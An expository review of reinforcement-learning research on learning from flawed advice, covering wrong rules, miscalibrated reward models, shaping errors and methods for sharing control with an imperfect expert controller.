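In the video game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby at the top of the screen. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand and colleagues removed the game's enemies, and their program learned a near-optimal policy by itself. Then they gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The program began to climb down ladders just to climb back up, the same kind of loop that Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist fell into. The Q-value of a step down includes the value of the rung below, where the program again overrated going up,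 so it overvalued the whole ladder.

Golivand and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write the rules a good player should follow, then scored each final policy by how many it satisfied. The program satisfied all three rules when it had no advice, only the ladder rule, or only a shaping reward. With both the ladder rule and the shaping reward, it satisfied two, a small drop. The ladder rule alone disrupted training but didn't lower the final score, so either the program recovered or the score is too coarse to reflect the loop.

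With a monkey back in the game, the program satisfied only one of the four rules, with or without this advance help. It did much better when it could ask an expert for advice after each round of training. It asked what to do in the state where its policy was least certain, meaning that it gave the actions the most nearly equal probabilities. Allowed three questions, it satisfied three rules, or all four if the expert also said which facts about the situation mattered. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, five questions raised the score from 21% to 44%, or to 75% with the relevant facts. For example, when the expert advised surfacing because oxygen was low, the program could apply this advice whatever else was nearby, whereas the ladder rule had no such condition.

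The expert gave good answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that asking protects a learner from bad advice. Asking might make the learner more vulnerable, since one that asks only when it is unsure has little knowledge it could use to reject a wrong answer.

### How much error a learner tolerates

Edmondson and Petrick (2025), in *Navigating Errors*, varied how often the advice was wrong. They used a shaping bonus to steer learners around the edge of a map. The natural route ran diagonally across the map, so they could tell from a learner's route whether it was following the advice. At each step they reversed the sign of the bonus with a fixed probability, which penalized good moves and rewarded bad ones. They trained four algorithms 15 times each at error rates from 0 to 50%.

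On a grid, a learner that kept its Q-values in a table took about twice as long to learn when 10% of the bonuses had the wrong sign, but became unreliable only near 40%. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, was unstable above 10%, although only one of its 60 runs at error rates up to 30% failed to find a good policy. The other two algorithms, SAC and PPO, had to roll a ball through a maze. SAC became unstable above 20% and couldn't learn reliably at 40%. PPO learned about as fast at 30% as with no errors, but collapsed at 50%.

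Edmondson and Petrick suspect that memory explains the difference. DQN and SAC store past steps with their bonuses and learn from them repeatedly, so a single wrong bonus counts many times. PPO and the table-based learner discard each step soon after using it. A program could recalculate the bonus each time it reuses a step rather than storing it, but Edmondson and Petrick haven't tried this. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so memory is only a plausible explanation.

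The tolerances look high partly because of the kind of error. If a bonus F has the wrong sign with probability e, its average is

(1 − e)F − eF = (1 − 2e)F

At e = 0.3, the learner still receives 40% of the correct bonus on average, along with a lot of noise. The advice becomes worthless on average only at e = 0.5. Below that, a learner that visits the same place often enough can average out the errors.

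A learner can't do this with a rule that is wrong in the same place every time. The advice to go around the edge was such a rule if the aim was to reach the goal quickly. SAC was still taking the long way when training ended. The maze bonus left out the factor γ from the potential-based formula, so the proof that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover it. But when Edmondson and Petrick made PPO take its average action in each state, it went diagonally, a route it had never taken in training, and they could not explain why.

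In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) made wrong advice as harmful as possible by having advisers recommend the action they rated worst. The learner moved around a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal that changed position every ten episodes, and each of five advisers knew the way to one of the positions. Mesto and Cruz varied how often the adviser was available and how often it was right, running each of 25 combinations 50 times. Learning failed when either availability or accuracy was below about 60%. Overall, they report a 159% improvement over an unadvised learner, but that baseline is weak because an unadvised learner can hardly cope with a goal that moves so often.

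Their learner also could not reject bad advice. Throughout training, it took the adviser's action whenever there was one. If an adviser was always available and right 60% of the time, the learner made the worst move on 40% of its steps, however much it had learned. We can therefore infer little from the 60% threshold about learners that can overrule their advisers.

### Rules written by language models

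When Kadkol and Wong ran the rules that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written for their grid games, they saw two typical failures. Sometimes the agent alternated between the same few actions without making progress, and sometimes it walked in a loop through the room. Each failure came from many interacting rules, so it was hard to tell which rule was at fault.

To study the effect on learning, they wrote three sets of rules by hand, matching the range of quality they had seen from the model. The bad set, described in the first section, checks only the square directly ahead. The good set puts the steps in the right order, and the best set also steers towards a target.

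In the two easier games, where the learner only had to reach a square or unlock a door, all three sets of rules led to similar returns within a million steps, and the bad rules mainly slowed early learning. In the game with the box in the next room, learners with the bad rules earned almost nothing for half a million steps and then levelled off near 0.1, while the others started at 0.3–0.4 and kept improving. One likely reason is that bad rules can still produce successes in an easy game. In the simplest game, following them usually led to the goal even though they didn't take its position into account, because the start and the goal never moved. A learner can build on such accidental successes, but they are less likely in the box game, which requires a whole series of correct steps.

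Kadkol and Wong then tested which mistakes matter. They took a correct eight-skill set of rules for the box game and replaced one or two skills with random actions. Acting at random in front of the door or the key did little harm. The rules alone still earned about 0.88, and the learner reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. Moving at random instead of walking to the box was much worse. The rules alone earned about 0.2, and the learner took nearly all of the two-million-step run to reach a level comparable to 0.9. When the walk to the door was also random, the learner levelled off at around 0.6.

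These learners started with estimates of how promising each situation was. Learners that had copied the advised actions suffered more from the same faults. After a temporary collapse, most of those with one random skill recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by the end, and one with two random skills ended at about 0.2.

An unaided learner earned almost nothing in the box game, so even badly damaged advice was better than none. Because that score could hardly fall any lower, the game could show the benefits of flawed advice but hardly any of its harm. Random actions are also a mild kind of error because they sometimes succeed by luck, while a rule that always sends the learner around the same loop never succeeds.

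Wrong advice can also mislead language models. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find targets on a map. Two of them, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini, reached more targets when they could see the whole map, but adding wrong directions to the same map reduced their successes. Wrong routes did harm only when they left the right path at the first step, and those that began along the right path helped. The two groups of routes were on different maps, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

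### False praise and missed praise

A vision-language model is a program that compares images with text. Engineers can use one to reward a learner for following written instructions, but the model may reward behaviour that doesn't follow them (false praise) or fail to reward behaviour that does (missed praise).

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested two such reward models in games where the true reward is rare. In a game of finding objects in the right order, PPO scored 24.9 without the extra rewards, but 12.4 and 19.4 with them. In *Crafter*, a survival game, it scored 16.8 without them, but 9.4 and 10.8 with them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the extra rewards made little difference.

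The reward models gave high scores to behaviour that contradicted the instruction, such as doing something it prohibited. They also rewarded steps done in the wrong order and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, falling off cliffs. Ordinary testing didn't reveal how serious these errors were. About 98% of the behaviour they rewarded in the *Crafter* test examples was correct, but a learner soon reaches situations that those examples don't cover. Some of the loss in *Crafter* was also due to the instructions, which set a fixed sequence of tasks and didn't cover how to respond to a zombie attack.

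Huang and colleagues separated the kinds of error by simulating reward models in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the game's own record of the player's position. Some learners also received an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The last column measures the reward collected over all of training, so learners that succeed sooner score higher.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Runs that reached the exit | Reward over training |
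|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Correct praise | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Exploration bonus and correct praise | 100% | 0.608 |
| Exploration bonus, with some praise for merely being near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Exploration bonus, with praise for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the order of the instructions didn't matter, the learner pursued the reward for the last one, walking to the door, even though it didn't have the key. Carrying out all the instructions would have earned more reward, but the learner almost never learned this in the time available.

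Huang and colleagues conclude that false praise is worse than missed praise. A reward model that misses everything is equivalent to having none, and learners with only the exploration bonus always reached the exit. This fits Cheng and colleagues' bound, in which overestimates built into the reward draw the learner towards the wrong states. But the comparison depends on the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, correct praise raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, so a reward model that missed all the praise would leave it at 0%.

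In another test, Huang and colleagues removed a percentage of the correct rewards for one group of learners and added small one-off rewards at the same percentage of places on the map for another. False praise again did more damage than missing rewards. But a map has far more places than correct rewards. With 1,000 places and 10 correct rewards, an error rate of 10% would remove one reward or add a hundred false ones. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the effect of false praise.

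Correct praise also had a drawback, because the instructions described a route that worked but was slower. Learners with only the exploration bonus discovered that they could jump straight to a rope, while the instructions sent the others by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues made the reward model stricter. It gives a reward only once for each instruction, and only when its confidence is very high. The reward is smaller for instructions that the model constantly marks as carried out. These changes raised one model's score in the object-finding game from 12.4 to 37.5. In *Crafter* they lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, because the player has to repeat some tasks, such as drinking water, to survive.

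### Wrong plans and misleading instructions

Researchers studied flawed advice before language models could supply it. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) used a maze in which a learner collects flags and earns 100 points for each one it brings to the exit. A planning program wrote a list of steps, and the learner's potential rose with each step it completed. The plans were wrong because they included flags that didn't exist.

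Suppose the plan sends the learner to room C for a missing flag. The learner gains potential by entering the room, can't complete the next step, and loses potential when it goes back to the corridor to look elsewhere. With up to three such flags in the plan, the learner was still performing below its best after 50,000 episodes, and its behaviour had hardly changed since episode 5,000. The shaping was potential-based, so in theory the missing flags should have done no harm in the long run. Efthymiadis and colleagues didn't include a learner without a plan, but they cite earlier work in the same maze in which a flawed plan was sometimes worse than none.

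Efthymiadis and colleagues also built a learner that corrects its plan. It tracks how often it finds each flag, and if it misses one too often, it searches every square of the room where that flag should be. If the flag isn't there, the learner deletes it from its knowledge and makes a new plan. After a few hundred episodes, this learner did as well as one given a correct plan from the start. The method needs a fact the learner can check and a simulator that lets it jump back to earlier positions during the search. They tested it only on flags that didn't exist, and left missing steps and steps in the wrong order for later work.

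Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote advice in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example,

◇(key ∧ ○◇door)

means "at some point reach the key, and at some point after that reach the door". The symbol ◇ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and ○ means "from the next step". The program keeps track of how much of the advice the learner has carried out, and it chooses the untried action that seems closest to the next part.

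In one grid world, a learner lost 10 points for stepping on a nail and earned 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues deliberately told it to visit every nail. It did badly at first but kept exploring until it found the best policy, as they proved it must in worlds without randomness.

Correct advice didn't always help. On ten larger maps with four rooms each, an unadvised learner never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch the keys and go to the doors wasn't enough either, because the learner kept falling into holes. It did best when the advice also told it to avoid nails and holes. Someone who tested only the advice about keys and doors might have dismissed it as useless, when it needed to be combined with another rule.

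### When the harm lasts

Recovery depends largely on whether the learner keeps having experiences that contradict the wrong rule. The learner sent to every nail recovered because it eventually tried everything else. In Kadkol and Wong's easier games, learners with bad rules still reached the goal often enough to learn from it. But the learner in *Montezuma's Revenge* that kept heading for the locked door rarely saw the larger reward. Even after Mesto and Cruz's learner found that an action was bad, it would take that action again the next time the adviser recommended it.

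So even when the true reward is higher than the reward for following the rule, the learner has to reach the true reward and be free to act on what it finds. Fading out the advice gives it that freedom but doesn't help it reach the reward. If the learner follows a bad rule for most of its training before the advice fades, the harm can last for the rest of the run.

An experiment can only show that harm lasted until the experiment ended. In Kadkol and Wong's experiment, the learners that had copied bad actions were still improving after two million steps, so they might have recovered fully in a longer run. The flag maze provides stronger evidence of lasting harm, because the learner made no real progress for 45,000 episodes.

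Good advice may also do harm if a program stores it and applies it too widely. Some programs reuse advice in similar situations to get more use out of it. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) examined an existing method that sorts situations into groups and reuses advice throughout a group. For a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, the standard way of choosing the number of groups gave only two, so advice that was right for one position of the legs could apply to a huge range of other positions. The program would then have made correct advice too general, as with the ladder rule. Liang and Cruz instead match situations with a neural network that summarises the last 16 states, and they report faster learning early in training.

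### What artificial errors leave out

The experiments that varied the error rate placed errors at random, but an expert with a wrong belief tends to make the same mistake every time. Suppose a learner passes each of five junctions ten times, and its adviser is right 80% of the time. If the errors are random, the learner gets the right direction about eight times at every junction and can follow the majority. If the adviser is always wrong about one junction and right about the other four, the learner gets the wrong direction all ten times at that junction. The adviser's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the learner can detect the errors by comparing pieces of advice only in the first. Tolerances such as 30% or 40% therefore don't carry over to human experts.

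In another respect, the experiments may be too pessimistic. Mesto and Cruz's advisers recommended the worst possible action, which experts rarely do. Experts more often recommend something reasonable that isn't quite the best, which reduces the return less each time. But this kind of error is harder to notice, because the difference in return between a good action and a slightly better one can be smaller than the ordinary variation between episodes. A learner could therefore keep a mediocre rule for much longer than a terrible one.

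The artificial tasks also make errors easy to expose. A learner can search a room and find that it has no flag, and in most of the grid worlds it can see everything that matters. But when an expert's rule leaves out a variable that nobody measures, such as the heat stored in a wall, the same recorded situation can require different actions on different days. With more experience, the learner would then get a better average, but it still couldn't identify when the rule applies.

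The most realistic errors in these experiments are the unplanned mistakes of language and vision-language models. They are also the hardest to draw conclusions from, because several things go wrong at once. For this reason, Kadkol and Wong stopped studying the model's own mistakes and instead damaged one skill at a time. Huang and colleagues turned to simulated reward models. Both changes made the cause of a failure clear, but the errors were somewhat less realistic.

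## Experiments that compare ways of using an imperfect controller

Many plants already run on a controller that works but could be better, often a PID controller, a feedback loop that sets its action from the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. Such an expert can supply an action in every state, and an engineer can measure its performance by running it. The engineer must still decide how much control a learner should leave to it, and for how long.

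Researchers have proposed several ways to use an imperfect controller, but each team tested its own method on its own tasks with its own expert. Berthelot and colleagues ran five methods on the same four simulated tasks, then deliberately damaged the expert controllers and ran the methods again.

### Four ways to share control

All five methods build on SAC, one of the algorithms from the experiments with wrongly signed bonuses. SAC trains two kinds of neural network, an *actor* that proposes actions and a *critic* that estimates their Q-values. It stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer and repeatedly draws old steps from it to correct the critic. It then adjusts the actor to propose actions with higher estimated Q-values.

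In the first method, imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), the expert and the actor each propose an action at every step, and the program takes the one with the higher Q-value, as estimated by the critic. The program makes the same comparison when it updates the critic, so each estimate assumes that the higher-rated action will be taken at the next step too.

Jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL) instead hands control from the expert to the learner. In the gradual version, the expert runs the first part of every episode and the learner finishes it. The expert's part shrinks during training from the whole episode to nothing, so the learner first practises the end of the task, starting from states that a competent controller has reached. In the other version, the expert runs every episode in full for a fixed first part of training, and then the learner takes over permanently.

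Residual reinforcement learning keeps the expert permanently and lets the learner add a correction:

action = expert's action + correction

The program keeps the corrected setting within the equipment's limits. According to *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), engineers usually multiply the correction by about 0.1. For a valve that runs from −1 to 1, an expert's setting of 0.2 could then become anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

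The last method, EDGE, is Berthelot and colleagues' own. It chooses between expert and actor at random, with odds that depend on a cautious value estimate. Several critics rate each action, and the program calculates

cautious value = lowest rating − κ × (highest rating − lowest rating)

so an action loses value when the critics disagree about it. If d is the expert's cautious value minus the actor's, the expert acts with probability

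1/(1 + e^(−d/τ))

Suppose two critics assign values of 10 and 11 to the expert's action and 9 and 14 to the actor's. With κ = 1, the cautious value is 9 for the expert's action and 4 for the actor's, so d = 5. With τ = 5, the expert acts 73% of the time and the actor 27%. IBRL compares the lowest values, 10 and 9, and would choose the expert every time.

In all five methods, the learner also receives the expert's internal state, such as the PID controller's running sum of past errors. Otherwise, that state would be another unmeasured variable, and the expert could respond differently to identical readings for no reason visible to the learner. In a shorter test on one of the tasks, hiding the internal state reduced EDGE's return by about 70%.

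### Results with sound experts

In the first task, an aircraft has to fly in a circle at a set height, and a crash ends the episode. The expert, a PID controller with fixed settings, can't follow a heading that keeps turning. In the second task, two pumps have to keep the liquid in a system of four tanks at set levels. The third task is to control a glass furnace that responds slowly to heating. In the last task, a simulated cheetah has to run fast, and its expert moves the legs in a fixed rhythm without checking where they are.

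Berthelot and colleagues trained each method 100 times on each of the first three tasks and 50 times on the cheetah, for a million steps each time. The learners' scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the expert's are plain averages over 16–20 runs.

| Method | Aircraft | Tanks | Furnace | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| Learner without an expert | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 667 |
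| Higher Q-value (IBRL) | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 814 |
| Gradual handover | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 818 |
| Single handover | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 774 |
| Bounded correction | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 739 |
| Cautious mixing (EDGE) | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751 |

A mediocre expert helped most on the aircraft. The expert itself scored less than half of the possible 10,000, but learners using it scored above 9,000 with four of the methods. The learner without an expert ended far below zero. On the furnace, all the learners finished within half a percent of each other, so the expert made hardly any difference. No method was best on every task, and on the tanks three methods did worse than learning without an expert.

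These results also came from careful tuning. For each method and task, the researchers tried 30 combinations of settings and ran each combination 20 times, for up to a million steps per run. That is up to 600 million steps for each method and task, which is possible only in a simulator.

### The critic's blind spot

Berthelot and colleagues explain how taking the action with the higher Q-value can hold a learner back, even though the expert acts only where it appears to be better. When the expert's action is chosen, it goes into the replay buffer with its result, and the critic gets better at rating it. The actor's proposal is not tried, so no new evidence corrects the critic's rating of it, yet the actor relies on those ratings to improve.

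Suppose the critic correctly rates the expert's action at 10 but rates the actor's at 9, when the actor's action would earn 11. The program always chooses the expert's action, so it collects no new data that would correct the 9. A learner whose starting Q-values are too low gets stuck in the same way. Mixing at random avoids this because the actor's actions still get tried sometimes.

The researchers predicted that the blind spot would do most harm when the expert is nearly unbeatable, because IBRL then keeps choosing the expert's actions. In a direct test on the tanks, IBRL averaged 239.7 and the learner without an expert averaged 244.0, a small difference with a 3% probability of arising by chance. On the furnace, where the expert is weaker, there was no such loss. But the tank result is poor evidence for this mechanism, because both handover methods scored even lower there and neither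 chooses between actions by their Q-values.

A shorter test on the aircraft, with 300,000 steps, showed a much larger effect. Always choosing the action with the higher ordinary rating scored 2,293, while choosing at random with odds based on the same ratings scored 6,109, which fits the explanation. However, always choosing the action with the higher cautious rating scored 5,468, even though the actor's lower-rated proposals still went untried. Overconfident ratings may have done as much harm as the missing trials. The harm seems to have been temporary on this task, because after a million steps IBRL scored slightly more than EDGE.

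### When the correction reaches its limit

The bounded correction did best on the tanks, where the expert is nearly right. It matched the expert there at the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps to do so. It did worst of the five methods on the aircraft, where the expert's errors are larger than the correction can undo, a failure Berthelot and colleagues call "saturation".

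Saturation may not be the whole explanation. The method scored 3,211 on the aircraft, but the expert alone scored about 4,766, which a learner that made no corrections would have matched. The expert's score varied so much between runs that this gap could be chance. If the gap is real, *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* identifies a possible reason. When the program scales corrections down to a tenth of their size, even a large change in the learner's output barely moves the final action, which makes good corrections hard for the critic to distinguish from bad ones.

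A better expert also makes corrections easier to learn. In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025), a robot learned corrections to two base policies, one trained for 100 steps and the other for 3,000. It learned faster and performed better in the end with the better base policy.

Berthelot and colleagues also tested the finished controllers with a constant error in the expert's actions or with noise in the sensor readings. On the aircraft, only the bounded correction still earned a positive return, an advantage of the limit that the table doesn't show.

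### The poisoned replay buffer

With a sound expert, the single handover was the best method on the aircraft, scoring 9,651. Its score fell to −6,590 when Berthelot and colleagues gave it a badly tuned expert, which they made by randomly altering the PID controller's settings.

In this method, the expert fills the replay buffer before the learner acts. If the expert flies badly, the learner starts with a lot of bad flight data and can't consult the expert again. The gradual handover and EDGE keep using the expert in new states while the learner gathers its own experience.

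The two scores exaggerate the reversal, because the runs with damaged experts lasted 300,000 steps instead of a million. EDGE also failed with the same expert, at −4,745, and the learner without an expert was still at −6,099 after a million steps. With the badly tuned expert, the single handover did about as poorly as learning without an expert, and the alternative did only somewhat better. The cheetah results are clearer evidence for the mechanism, because the single handover lost most of its score when the expert was badly tuned and no other method had a comparable loss.

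Storing a flawed expert's actions isn't harmful in itself. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a car boxed in by two slow vehicles. To escape, the car had to drop back and change lanes through the gap behind the second vehicle. SAC alone never found this manoeuvre, because it begins with several steps of lower reward. A simple hand-written controller always escaped, but it drove so cautiously that its reward was only 24.7, compared with 21.3 for SAC alone, which stayed trapped.

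Zhang and colleagues put 200 episodes of the controller's driving into the replay buffer and added a bonus to each of its actions. They also penalised the learner early in training for departing from the controller's choices. The learner always escaped and earned 44.9. With the stored driving but no penalty, it still always escaped, but it crashed in 5% of the tests. With the penalty but no stored driving, it never escaped, even though the controller always did.

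Unlike the badly tuned PID controller, this expert solved the task, but slowly. The learner also gradually stopped rehearsing the expert's driving, which fell from 60% of the steps drawn from memory to zero over 1,000 episodes. However, the training and test traffic had the same set-up, with nobody following the car, so the experiment can't show how the learner would cope in other conditions.

### Choosing a method, or deploying the expert

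Berthelot and colleagues use these failures to derive a rule for choosing a method. They measure the expert's quality as its return divided by the return a learner reaches without the expert.

| Situation | Recommended | To avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality above about 90%, and failure doesn't end the episode | Bounded correction | Higher Q-value |
| Quality below about 60%, and failure doesn't end the episode | Higher Q-value or gradual handover | Bounded correction |
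| Failure ends the episode | Gradual handover or cautious mixing | Bounded correction |
| The expert may be badly tuned during training | Gradual handover or cautious mixing | Single handover |
| Noise or a constant error after deployment | Bounded correction | |

They offer this as guidance for others to test. They drew it from the same four tasks that revealed the failures, so it has not yet been tested on new ones. It also does not cover an expert of 80% quality, like the furnace's, and none of the methods was best when the expert was badly tuned and the deployed system was also noisy.

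The measure of quality is also hard to use in practice. An engineer would have to estimate the unaided learner's return from a pilot run, about a tenth as long as full training, or assume that the expert is weak. On the aircraft, the unaided learner's return was negative, which makes the ratio meaningless. The reported percentages (98% for the tanks, 80% for the furnace, 50% for the aircraft and 36% for the cheetah) match the expert's return divided by that of the best learner in the table, a figure nobody can know before trying all the methods.

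Sometimes the best choice is to use the expert alone, without training a learner. On the tanks, the best learner scored 250.4 and the expert 246, a difference well within the uncertainty of the expert's average. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that an expert this good should be deployed directly, although they can't rule out that a training run of five or ten million steps would beat it. They conclude the same about the furnace, but their results don't support this, because every learner there earned about 25% more than the expert, including the one trained without an expert.

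### Withdrawing the expert as the learner improves

The right fixed schedule for withdrawing the expert depends on how good the expert is, which the engineer may not know. Two methods from 2026 let the learner's progress influence when the expert acts.

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) let the learner act whenever the critic rates its proposed action at least a small margin above the highest rating so far in the episode. Otherwise the expert usually acts, but the learner still acts with a probability that falls during each episode and rises from one episode to the next. The expert doesn't act during the last tenth of training, and the finished controller runs without it.

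They also prove a limit on what removing the expert can cost. Suppose the controller with the expert's help settles within a distance r of its goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Let Δ be the greatest distance between its path and that of the learner alone, averaged over many pairs of runs. Then for any extra distance δ, the learner alone settles within r + δ of the goal with probability at least

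1 − ε − Δ/δ

If the assisted controller succeeds 95% of the time, Δ is 2 cm, and δ is 20 cm, then the learner alone succeeds at least 85% of the time. An engineer can estimate Δ by running both controllers in a simulator. The bound is weak in a very noisy system, because even two runs of the same controller would drift apart.

One of their tests used an underwater vehicle whose expert steered straight through a contaminated area, and another used a robot whose expert drove past a treasure on the way to its goal. Over ten runs per task, the trained learners reached the goal more reliably than those from the other methods tested, and their returns were at least as high. However, both experts reached their goals, which the method's guarantees require.

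Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, manage without that condition. They divide each episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps, and a weighted coin decides whether the expert or the learner controls the next block. The weight of the coin, which they call the expert share, is itself something the program learns. It rises or falls with the average of

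Q(s, expert takes the next block) − Q(s, learner takes the next block)

Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the state, blocks with and without the expert start from the same mix of situations, which makes the comparison fair. The comparison gives a running average of the difference an engineer would see by replaying an episode with and without the expert. Blocks are needed because a single step hardly affects the return, so the difference would be lost in the noise.

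The program also subtracts a penalty for using the expert, in proportion to how much the results of blocks vary. The penalty favors the learner when the two perform equally well. When Affinita and colleagues removed the penalty, the expert was still acting at the end of training on 13 of 25 robot tasks. The learner also imitates the expert's actions during the expert's blocks, so those steps contribute to its training.

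One experiment tested whether worse experts are phased out sooner, using as the expert a controller that plans with a model of a cart and pole. With an exact model, the expert's share of control reached zero after 9.8 million steps. When the model made the cart and pole 90% too light, it reached zero after 2.2 million steps, and the learner still ended up performing better than one trained without an expert.

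### An expert that never reaches the goal

Affinita and colleagues also tested their method with an expert that always fails. A small object has to cross a frozen lake of 36 × 36 squares, a third of which are holes that end the episode. Walls of holes with alternating gaps force it along a winding route of 123 squares. The ice is slippery, so 30% of pushes send the object at a right angle to the intended direction. The only reward is for reaching the goal.

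The expert finds the shortest route on the map and steers along it. But the shortest route passes close to the corners of holes, and the expert's plan takes no account of slipping. It never reached the goal. After 20 million steps, the learners did as follows on their own, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No expert (PPO) | 0% |
| Copying the expert, then PPO | 0% |
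| Imitation penalty that fades (Kickstarting) | 3.7% |
| Gradual handover, adapted to PPO | 27.6% |
| Learned expert share | 98.5% |

The expert's general route was right, but its details were wrong. The learner without an expert never left the starting area, so it never received a reward to learn from. The learner that began by copying the expert followed the expert's route into a hole. With the learned share, the expert kept bringing the learner to parts of the lake it wouldn't have reached alone, and the learner could find out how to avoid the holes during its own blocks. It kept the expert's route but moved away from the edges.

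An expert's own success rate can therefore be a poor guide to its value as a teacher. This expert's return was zero, so an engineer who tested it by return would have discarded it. The result wouldn't hold for every failing expert. One that headed for the wrong side of the lake would have taken the learner to places where there was nothing to find. The learned share also wasn't always the best method. In a grid game with lava, where the expert earned only 15% of the possible return, the learned share reached 0.42, while withdrawing the expert on a fixed schedule reached 0.64.

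### Earlier work with several experts

A single expert share can't reflect that an expert is good in some states and bad in others. Earlier researchers had tried to use such differences by learning from several flawed experts. MAMBA (2020) and its successor MAPS (2023) estimated how much reward each expert would collect starting from each state, and imitated the most promising expert there. In principle, switching between experts does at least as well as the best single expert, because one can take over where another is weak.

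But if every expert is bad in some state, the learner still imitates the least bad of them. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, corrected this by adding the learner to the list of candidates. In states where the learner has the highest estimated value, it learns from reward instead of imitating. When choosing which candidate to try, their program adds the uncertainty to each expert's estimate and subtracts it from the learner's, so it picks the learner only where the learner is clearly better.

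On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the learner scored 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them alone. The experts were learned policies saved at different stages of training, so they had different strengths. Several human experts who learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook would all fail in the same states, so switching between them would not help.

### Requiring improvement over the rule

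The same idea of holding a learner to an expert's standard also works when the expert knowledge is a bonus, since a policy trained only on the bonus can serve as the expert. Lee, Hong and Agrawal do this in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One maximises only the bonus, or heuristic reward. The other maximises the true return J plus the heuristic return H, on the condition that

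J(learner) ≥ J(policy trained on the heuristic alone)

The program enforces this by adjusting a weight α, which is never negative. The learner's reward at each step is

(1 + α) × true reward + heuristic reward

α rises when the learner earns less true reward than the heuristic policy, which gives the true reward more weight, and falls when the learner earns more. Each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the second policy needs no extra data.

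On 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristics, HEPO had a 62% probability of beating the policy trained on the heuristic alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than ignoring the heuristic. The test was unfavourable to shaping because the researchers used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and a reward for one step is usually a poor estimate of how promising a state is in the long run.

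Lee and colleagues then asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience in robotics, to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students had little time, but could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. Half worked with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. On a scale where 1 is the score of PPO with the benchmark's engineered reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO 0.44. HEPO was clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

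One student mistakenly gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. Two others got a sign wrong, so their reward increased as the arm moved away from the cabinet.

The constraint gives little protection against a mistake like the wrong sign. If the heuristic policy never opens the cabinet, its true return is zero, and any learner satisfies the condition, even one that also never opens it. α then has no reason to rise, and the learner trains on the plain sum of the true and the wrong reward. HEPO therefore protects best when the rule is roughly right, because the learner must then match a policy that performs reasonably well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that HEPO reaches the best policy.

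## Testing a rule by rerunning episodes with and without it

HEPO compares the learner's overall return with that of a policy trained on the rule, so it can't show in which situations the rule is right. An engineer with a simulator can test this directly by putting the system in a given state, running it once with the rule's action and once without, and comparing the returns.

### The test and its guarantee

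Let π be the learner's current policy and s a state in which the rule recommends an action. The quantity to measure is

D(s) = Q^π(s, rule's action) − Q^π(s, π's action)

For both Q-values, the controller follows π from the next step on, so the two runs differ in only one decision. D is positive if that change raises the expected return.

Now suppose the engineer builds a new policy that takes the rule's action wherever D is zero or more, and π's action everywhere else. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, guarantees that the new policy earns at least as much as π from every state. The proof adds one step at a time. Using the new policy for one step and then going back to π earns at least as much as using π throughout, because the new policy departs from π only where D isn't negative. The same is true in whatever state comes next, so two steps of the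 new policy are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on:

V^π(s) ≤ return with one new step ≤ return with two new steps ≤ … ≤ V^new(s)

A rule therefore doesn't have to be right in general to be useful. Even a poor rule does no harm if the controller follows it only where it passes the test.

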